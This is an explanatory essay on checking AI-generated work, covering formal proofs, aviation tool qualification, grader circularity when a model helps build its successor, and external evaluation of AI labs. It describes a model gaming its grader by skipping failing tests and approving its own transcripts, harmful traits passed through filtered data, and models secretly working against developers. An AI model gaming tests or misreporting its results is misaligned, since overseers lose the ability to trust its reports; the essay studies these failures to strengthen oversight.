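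In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A mathematician has to check the whole argument in a manuscript that has no Lean proof. If there is a complete Lean proof, she can skip the steps and concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim.

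The remaining check, that the theorem expresses what the engineer meant to prove, can be difficult. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the level in a water tank never falls below zero, and an assistant represents the level as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The theorem is then true of every possible control program, including one that keeps pumping from an empty tank, so a valid proof of it doesn't show that the engineer's program avoids this fault.

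A theorem can also depend on assumptions that are never all true at once. If someone proves that a bridge is safe whenever the load is both above 10 tonnes and below 5 tonnes, the proof doesn't apply to any real bridge. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, which helps to find assumptions that the author added as axioms. But a person still has to read the conditions in the theorem itself, and it helps to work through one realistic case that meets them all.

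If the same model writes the claim in English, the formal theorem and the proof, Lean can rule out mistakes only in the proof. A lab should therefore have someone who knows the problem write, or at least approve, the formal theorem before the assistant starts on the proof. For software, a proof covers only what the formal model describes, so a proof about a control program doesn't cover, for instance, a faulty sensor.

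### Physical measurements

A physical measurement can reveal errors in both the program and the theory behind it. The steel bar from the previous section should bend by 12.5 mm, but the agent's simulation gave 3.1 mm. An engineer could hang the load on a real bar and measure how far the end drops. A reading of 12.8 mm, accurate to within 0.5 mm, would rule out the agent's figure. It would not show whether the true value is 12.5 or 12.9 mm, and it would apply only to this bar and this load.

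The gauge must also be accurate, because repeating the measurement would not reveal an error in its scale, as with the detector distance at the beamline. The engineer can calibrate the gauge by measuring metal blocks of known thickness across the range she will use. She should repeat this after the experiment in case it has drifted.

A measurement may also be less independent than it looks, since most instruments produce a voltage or an image that software turns into a result. If an assistant wrote that software, the same mistake could affect both the prediction and the measurement. Suppose an agent uses a camera to measure a part and enters the wrong number of pixels per millimetre. Photographs from three angles will give the same wrong length. A caliper would expose the mistake because it doesn't use the camera's scale.

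| Check | What it can establish | How a mistake can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gives the expected output for the chosen inputs | The expected output is wrong, or nobody tested the input that fails |
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions | The theorem does not describe the real problem |
| Physical measurement | A real object had a certain value, within the uncertainty | The instrument is miscalibrated, or its software shares the assistant's mistake |

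These checks fail for different reasons, so together they usually miss fewer errors than three AI reviewers would. But they can all be based on the same misunderstood requirement, so they don't replace validation.

### How aviation decides which tools to trust

Aircraft makers have long used software tools to write and check other software, and they have rules for when they need evidence that a tool itself is reliable. DO-178C, published by the standards body RTCA in 2011, sets objectives for the software in civil aircraft. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool, which means showing that a project can rely on it for a particular purpose.

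Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output the way the standard requires. A tool that generates code doesn't need qualification if engineers review and test the code as if a person had written it, but it does if they skip some of this checking because they trust the tool.

The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be. A failure could be catastrophic at Level A but would have only minor effects at Level D. The table gives the tool qualification level, from 1 (strictest) to 5 (least strict).

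| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when the project also uses the tool's results to cut back other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

DO-330 requires less evidence for a tool that can miss errors but not insert them. An inserted error can make good software dangerous by itself, but a tool that misses errors does harm only if the software already contains one and no other check finds it. The middle row covers projects that rely on a tool for more than the task it performs, such as a project that uses a tool to search code for certain faults and then also skips some of the tests that would have caught other faults.

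At level 5, the project mainly has to state what the tool must do and show that it does this in the setting where engineers will use it. At level 1, the tool's makers have to develop it about as rigorously as the most critical aircraft software, with detailed requirements and tests that exercise its code thoroughly.

This way of sorting tools also works well for AI assistants. If an assistant drafts code that people and tests then check in full, the evidence comes from those checks. If a lab merges the code unread, the assistant belongs in the first row. An AI reviewer that adds comments to a full human review needs little evidence, but one that replaces the human reviewer needs more. The AI reviewer needs still more evidence if the lab also drops tests because it approved the change.

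The strictest evidence is much harder to produce for an AI assistant. A conventional code generator has requirements for each part, and engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can trace a rule such as "never drop a minus sign" to particular numbers. A lab could therefore hardly qualify an assistant at level 1 in the way that DO-330 intends.

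### A tool that gives different answers

DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Most language models do not meet this condition, and even small changes in how a task is presented can affect their output. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two pieces of code. For general-purpose models from outside developers, accuracy differed by 8–24% from a measure that accounts for sensitivity to the order of the two options.

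Making the output repeatable would solve only part of the problem, because a deterministic tool can give the same wrong answer every time. Repeatability mainly makes the evidence easier to interpret. A deterministic reviewer that catches a planted error once will catch it again under the same conditions, while a reviewer whose output varies might miss it in half of all later runs.

DO-178C offers a more useful goal, which is that a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. To test an AI reviewer against this goal, a lab could plant the same errors in work for the AI and for human reviewers, run the AI several times on each piece, and compare catch rates. If the AI catches 90 of 100 different errors, its true catch rate on similar errors could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. If human reviewers catch 88%, the lab can't yet conclude that the AI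 is as good.

The result applies only to the model, instructions and settings that the lab tested, and to errors like the planted ones. When the developer updates the model, the lab has to repeat at least part of the comparison. Some assistants change every few months, so the lab should record the exact version and prevent automatic updates where the supplier allows it.

It is often easier to let the assistant's output vary and check it with a fixed program. For example, an assistant could write a different proof on every run, but the proof checker Lean would accept only valid ones. The lab then needs strong evidence that Lean works correctly and that the theorem states what the lab wants to prove, but very little evidence that the assistant is reliable. The same approach works for a schedule, a circuit layout or a set of machine settings, as long as an ordinary program can check every requirement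 that matters.

Regulators have taken different positions on AI whose output varies. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. A fixed language model can still answer the same question in two ways, so the distinction doesn't settle how to qualify one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, from November 2025, proposes detailed guidance on trustworthy AI. Both documents are mainly about AI in aviation products and operations. When an assistant helps write conventional flight software, DO-178C still requires someone to check the output or qualify the tool.

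Medicine regulators have addressed the question more directly. The European Commission's draft *Annex 22* (July 2025), on AI in the manufacture of medicines, would prohibit critical uses of models that can give different outputs for identical inputs, and it specifically names generative AI and large language models. For less critical uses, a qualified person would have to make sure the output is suitable. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a more flexible approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs. The evidence required would depend on how much a decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. This resembles the reasoning behind DO-330, and it could allow a model whose outputs vary if enough other evidence supported the decision.

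## Checking an assistant that helped to build itself or its successor

DO-330 requires more evidence for a tool that can insert errors than for one that can only miss them. An assistant at an AI developer may insert errors and also miss them, because it helps to build the next model and then helps to evaluate it.

### From one model to the next

The assistant may write training code, example data and practice tasks for the new model, along with graders, which are programs or models that score each attempt at a task. Training changes the new model in whatever way raises those scores. Afterwards, the assistant may read the new model's transcripts and report whether the model is good enough to use.

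Suppose the old model treats a coding task as finished when no test fails, and it writes a grader that follows this rule. During training, the new model sometimes marks a difficult test "skip", so the test doesn't run and can't fail. The grader passes these attempts, so training makes the habit more common. The old model then reviews the transcripts, finds no failed tests, and approves them. The new model, which now has the habit, writes the next grader. Nobody intended this, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake about skipped tests won't notice a problem at any step.

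At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the merged code, reviews changes before they merge, and judges whether Claude Code sessions succeeded. People still choose the problems and approve the results, but some no longer look closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced.

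### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar circle in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version translates the source code of the next.

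Thompson pointed out that a compiler's machine code can contain something that is missing from its source code. Someone could alter a compiler so that it adds an unwanted function to a certain program, and also adds the alteration to every new version of the compiler. People could then read every line of the source code without finding the alteration, because each new compiler would get it from the old compiler and not from the source code.

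David A. Wheeler published an answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose a lab distrusts compiler A but has its source code, and has an independently written compiler B. The lab uses B to translate A's source code. The resulting compiler should behave exactly like A, although its machine code will differ because B translates in its own way. The lab then uses this new compiler to translate A's source code again, and compares the result, bit by bit, with what A produces from the same source.

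Two compilers that behave identically must give identical translations, so a match shows that A's machine code corresponds to its source code. Compiler B may have many faults of its own, as long as it doesn't share A's hidden one. A match would not reveal an ordinary mistake in the source code, so someone still has to read that code.

A lab can't run this test on a trained model. Training code and data don't specify a model's behaviour in a form that someone could read and approve. Training runs with different random seeds also produce different models, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either model was faulty. Repeating a large training run with code, data and graders from an unrelated assistant would cost far too much to do routinely.

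Models also pass on faults less exactly than compilers do. A bad habit may fade when the new model learns from other data, or grow stronger if a grader rewards it. An inherited fault is therefore less certain to persist than the one in Thompson's compiler, but the lab can't find it by looking for an exact copy.

Wheeler's idea of a second route is still useful. A lab could have another developer's model write a second grader for the same tasks and then read the transcripts on which the two graders disagree. This would find some faults, but models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so the second grader is less independent than a good compiler B.

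### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a model's training data doesn't always reveal what the model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model without the preference had no such effect.

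Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained another model on insecure code until it often gave hostile or dangerous answers, then had it generate numbers. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers still gave such answers nearly 10% of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models (the starting models that a developer trains further).

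A tiny invented model shows why the starting point matters. It has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and responds to a question described by two numbers, u and v, with

answer = a × u + b × v

The teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1. The teacher then acquires a trait that raises its a to 2, so its answer to the question (1, 0) rises from 1 to 2. The student never sees that question. It learns only to copy the teacher's answer to (1, 3), which is 5. The student's own answer is initially 4, and the smallest change that gives 5 raises its a to 1.1 and its b to 1.3. That change also raises its answer to (1, 0) from 1 to 1.1, closer to the teacher's.

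A student that started with a = 0 and b = 3 would answer 9 to the question (1, 3). The smallest correction would lower its a to −0.4, so its answer to (1, 0) would move away from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, small training steps never move a student away from its teacher's trait if the two started from the same point, whatever the data are about.

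A developer that builds two releases on one base model, and trains the later one on the earlier one's output, is using much the same setup as these experiments. Removing suspicious words from the data may not be enough, so the developer also has to test how the new model behaves. It could also generate the data with an unrelated model, though ordinary wrong answers in the data can mislead any student model. The experiments trained each student on narrow data from a single teacher. A real training mix would probably weaken the effect, but it's unclear by how much.

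### Fifty transcripts scored by hand

Suppose the new model makes 1,000 attempts at coding tasks, and the grader that ignores skipped tests passes 680 of them. In 80 of those 680, the model skipped a test that its code would have failed. The true pass rate is therefore 60%, but the lab measures 68%. If the previous model's true rate was 64%, the lab would report progress even though the new model is worse.

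To check the grader, a person takes 50 of the 1,000 transcripts at random and scores them without seeing its verdicts. If the person recognises every wrong pass,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.08)^50 = 1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 98%

Scoring 50 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes about 12 hours. This would probably reveal that the grader has a fault, but it would not measure the fault precisely. The person should expect to find about four wrong passes, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. If the grader wrongly passed only 1% of the transcripts, the person would have to score 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding a wrong pass.

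The person checking may also miss errors. If they overlook half of the grader's wrong passes, the chance of finding at least one falls from 98% to 87%. Drawing all 50 transcripts from the 680 that the grader passed would raise that chance to 95%, because wrong passes are more common in that group. The lab would then need a separate sample to find good work that the grader had failed.

It would be much faster to have the old model reread all 1,000 transcripts. But if it has the same misunderstanding as the grader it wrote, this won't help. We can write the result of any check as

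reported pass rate = true pass rate + shared error + the check's own error

Apart from small errors of their own, the grader and the old model both give 68%, which is the true 60% plus the 8-point error they share. The shared error cancels out when the lab compares the two results, so their agreement is no evidence that the error is absent. Averaging a hundred such checks would reduce only the small errors, bringing the lab closer to 68%, not 60%. This is the extreme case of the correlated misses described in the previous section. The lab can discover the 8-point error only with a check that doesn't share it, such as the scores given by hand.

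That link could be a person, a set of tests that people wrote before either model existed, or a measurement of a physical result. But a person who reads the old model's summary of each transcript, or applies scoring rules that the old model wrote, can easily repeat its mistake, and so may not be outside the circle. Checks from outside the circle are also an important protection against a model deliberately biasing a grader.

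After finding the fault, the lab has to check where else it used the grader. If the grader only measured the finished model, the lab can correct the grader and score everything again. If the grader also supplied the rewards in training, correcting it won't remove the habit the model has already learned. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* warns that the lab may never detect such a flaw, and that repairing it can mean retraining the model.

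### Claude's ratings of Anthropic's progress

The same problem affects developers' published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* explains that "leads" means the AI does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work but doesn't have to understand it.

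A Claude model might overrate or underrate Claude's part in the work. If one model rated every month in the same way, a constant bias could distort the 26% but could hardly explain the whole rise from less than 1%. People could check the 26% by rating a random sample of tasks. If they rated 100 tasks and found that Claude led 26 of them, the true share would probably lie between 18% and 35%, a wide range that would still rule out 10%.

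Asking employees instead of a model introduces other problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk.

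The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

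Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only the high answers, so it would have missed any employees who misread the question and answered too low.

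METR also objected to the survey's wording. The opening lines said that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the main question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged low answers. METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their work accurately, because participants' sense of their speed in its own trial had differed from their measured speed.

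A broader objection was that AI could be dangerous without automating all of research. If it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously, and the survey question about replacing a researcher would not fully measure this risk.

Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people in the follow-up never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the published count inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

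METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the survey. This included METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any credible report, months after release, that the model had automated an important field of research. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

In a later review with more access, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The scores measure performance on well-specified tasks, so they don't show that every part of Anthropic's research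 doubled in speed.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's next public risk report, from August, and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In this case, outside review changed the assessment as well as the quality of the evidence.

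METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

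That argument is reasonable, since the worry is that AI development will accelerate. But the public can't see the data and has to rely on METR's judgement about it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

A company can have a person approve every change and still lose track of how its systems work. To guard against this, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that independent auditors choose a piece of finished work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would have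 to answer for it, no matter how much of it AI did.

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The team gets little notice and may use software to find and display its work, but not to generate answers. Someone in the team must be able to explain each important part, but no one person has to know everything. The depth of understanding required depends on the subject.

| Depth required | Subjects |
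|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | What happens inside the trained model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row is there because nobody in the industry can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so auditors would not fail a team for being unable to do so.

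If a team fails the check, it must pause development of the work and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until it has closed the gap in its understanding. A team with a smaller gap passes conditionally, with a deadline for closing it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw affected releases. The results must not count against anyone in performance reviews, because people who fear punishment would hide what they don't know.

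Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional case, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. Five people run a program that trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best combined score. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where the code does this. In fact, an unfinished run receives the median score of the finished runs for every measure it lacks, so it could outrank runs that completed the tests. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, so the team fails, even though every pull request had passed review.

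The formula used for the 50 transcripts also gives the number of audits needed. If a team would fail on 25% of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These calculations assume that failures are unrelated, but one poorly understood component can cause several. They also assume that auditors recognise every failure. At low failure rates, auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of choosing work at random.

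One possible sign is a fall in human review, which Bodkin and colleagues measured in the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations. These projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted pull requests contained traces of AI use. The share that used AI may be higher, because many tools leave no trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

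That gap depends on how one takes the average.

| Pull requests with human review | AI-assisted | No detected AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, counting every pull request equally | 61.9% | 79.8% |
| February 2026, weighting projects by contributors | 74.6% | 76.3% |
| March 2026, counting every pull request equally | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| March 2026, weighting projects by contributors | 77.1% | 76.2% |

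A few very busy projects can determine the result when every pull request counts equally. Weighting projects by their number of regular contributors almost eliminates the gap in February and slightly reverses it in March. Most developers therefore don't seem to neglect AI-assisted work in particular. The low review rate is probably concentrated in projects where relatively few people submit a great many pull requests. An unreviewed error in one of these projects can still do harm, however few people work on the code.

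Bodkin and colleagues also looked at 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. These accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of their work that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, the reviewed share fell less, to about 40%. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and did not establish whether the accounts used AI.

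None of these figures measures understanding, and open-source projects may differ greatly from the private work of OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time. They admit that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. A pilot could check whether the audits were too easy by including a few volunteers who had only skimmed the work they were defending.

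### The case for not reading the code

Almost no programmer reads the machine code that a compiler produces, and software would be far worse if everyone had to. One could argue that AI-written code is the next layer, and that engineers should state what they want, test the result, and stop reading the code in between. Some developers are moving in this direction. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was moving towards a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and people step in only when something unusual happens.

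The comparison with compilers is partly right, because reading code is slow, reviewers miss many errors, and a good test or proof can be better evidence than a tired person's approval. But some good reasons for trusting compilers don't yet apply to assistants. A programming language's rules determine what a correct translation must do, while a request in ordinary English leaves much of this open and the assistant guesses the rest. A programmer who ignores the machine code can also still read and understand the source code. If she stops reading that too, she has only the request and the tests, and the assistant may have written the tests.

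Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can help people but can't replace their understanding until someone has shown that the review is good enough. They cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Such approval is a weak check if the person giving it doesn't know what they are approving.

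Their proposal doesn't require anyone to read every line. In the fictional case, the team needed to know how the program ranked unfinished runs, and it could have found out by testing the program on a run that stopped early. An engineer can reasonably skip reading the code of an internal dashboard if its numbers match an independent source. Graders, training data and the programs that choose between models deserve much more attention, because the lab uses them to decide whether everything else works.

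### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing then is too late because serious problems can arise during training or internal use. By the time of release, a model may also have helped to build its successor.

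Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds this work and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may still do the work well, but the relationship gives outsiders a reason to doubt a favourable report.

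METR has fewer financial ties. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged legal advice or, by default, the architecture of the models.

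Anthropic can remove information in narrow, predefined categories from METR's reports but can't veto publication. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly. This is an improvement on the review of the February report, when Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but didn't use it.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations. Each has a narrower job than METR's at Anthropic.

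| Assessor | Main subject at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward, including failures that its tests missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

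The METR and Transluce assessments are the most relevant to this circularity because they cover the tests as well as the model. If OpenAI's evaluations had a fault like the grader that ignored skipped tests, an outsider with the transcripts could find it. Outside assessors have little time, however. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work at OpenAI for four months.

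Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the arrangement in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

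Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also restrict what it can publish. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would have trouble doing her job.

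Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

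Evaluators can find a faulty grader and publish the finding, but the company may still release the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on such decisions. A comprehension audit, which tests whether staff understand what they approve, would have more influence because a failure would stop the release. But the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI don't include such an audit.

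## Deciding how much to check: a worked example

Most labs have a small staff and a long queue of changes, and few will ever have an outside evaluator on site. They must decide which changes a person should read. A simple calculation helps, even when its first numbers are guesses, because it shows which guesses affect the decision.

The lab in this example and its costs are invented. Its assistant makes 400 changes a month, and the lab sorts them by what an error would cost if every check missed it. For 40 changes, such as those to equipment controls or customer billing, a missed error costs $20,000 on average. For 120 changes to tools that the staff use daily, it costs $1,000. For the other 240, mostly to internal reports, it costs $50. In each group, 5% of changes contain an error. A review takes someone an hour, costs $100 and catches 60% of errors.

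The 60% is a reasonable first guess. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. But people wrote that software decades ago, so the lab should replace the guess with its own measurement as soon as it can.

### Which changes repay a review

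With a price attached, the escaped-error formula gives

expected saving per review = error rate × catch rate × cost of an escaped error

| Cost of an escaped error | Changes per month | Expected saving per review | Expected monthly loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 40 | $600 | $40,000 |
| $1,000 | 120 | $30 | $6,000 |
| $50 | 240 | $1.50 | $600 |

Only in the first group does an hour of a person's review save more than it costs. Reviewing all 400 changes would cost $40,000 and leave $18,640 in expected losses, for a total of $58,640. Reviewing none would cost less, at $46,600. Reviewing only the 40 expensive changes would reduce the total to $26,600.

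The lab doesn't need precise costs, because a review breaks even when an escaped error costs about $3,300. The lab would make the same decision if errors in the first group cost $10,000 instead of $20,000. The cost should include only the extra expense of finding the error late, because someone has to repair the error either way.

The other 360 changes get automated tests, and a person reads a small random sample of them to test the lab's assumptions. Each of these reviews still costs more than it saves by finding errors. But in the $1,000 group, full review would save more than it costs if the error rate were above about 17%, and a sample can show whether it is.

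In the $50 group, an hour's review would save only $30 even if every change were wrong, so no error rate could justify it. The greater danger is that someone has put a change in the wrong group. If 1% of the group's 240 changes belong in the $20,000 group, they add $2,400 a month to the expected losses, four times the original $600. It makes sense to spend a few minutes on each sampled change, checking only whether it is in the right group.

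This plan needs about 40 hours of full review a month instead of 400, plus the time spent on the samples. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) predicts that companies will move in this direction, automating the evidence for low-risk changes and saving human attention for high-risk ones. It notes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the results.

Reviewers also need to know which changes would be expensive to get wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and one that even a careful person will make when the harm from a missed defect feels remote. It describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. The lab could put the $20,000 figure at the top of the pull request.

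### A second and a third review

After one review, 2% of the changes in the first group still contain an error (5% × 40%). If a second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's, the second review saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $240, which is more than its $100 cost. If the second reviewer has similar blind spots and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the review saves $80, which is less than it costs.

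Two independent reviews leave errors in 0.8% of changes. A third review would save $96, slightly less than it costs. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an experiment by Porter and colleagues with a similar result. Teams of two inspectors found significantly more defects than one inspector, but teams of four found little more than teams of two.

### What a nine-cent review changes

A check that catches 20% of the remaining errors may still be worth having if it costs much less than $100. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, measured the cost and catch rate of AI review. They gave Claude models 90 patches (proposed code changes) that other agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed their original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests or a later check of the labels.

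Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 53% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones, for about nine cents a review. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review. The labels are also debatable for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, because the original request may not have required what the stronger test checked. Some of the reviewer's apparent misses may therefore have been correct decisions.

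Suppose the lab gets the same rates on its own changes, and a person spends half an hour ($50) on each rejection. For every 100 changes, the AI rejects about 2.6 of the five wrong ones and 5.4 of the 95 correct ones. Handling those eight rejections costs about $400, and running the model costs $9. In the $1,000 group, the check prevents escaped errors that would have cost about $2,600, so it is worthwhile. In the $50 group, it saves only $130, so it is worthwhile only if handling a rejection takes less than about nine minutes.

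False alarms therefore matter far more than the price of the model. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, cost less than half a cent per review at medium effort but rejected 20% of the correct patches, counting unusable answers as rejections. At the same half-hour per rejection, it would cost this lab about $1,040 per 100 changes, two and a half times as much as Opus, and catch fewer errors.

The AI reviewer is well worth its cost as a second check on the $20,000 group. Even if it caught only 20% of the errors the human reviewer missed, it would save $80 per change and cost about $3, mostly for handling false alarms.

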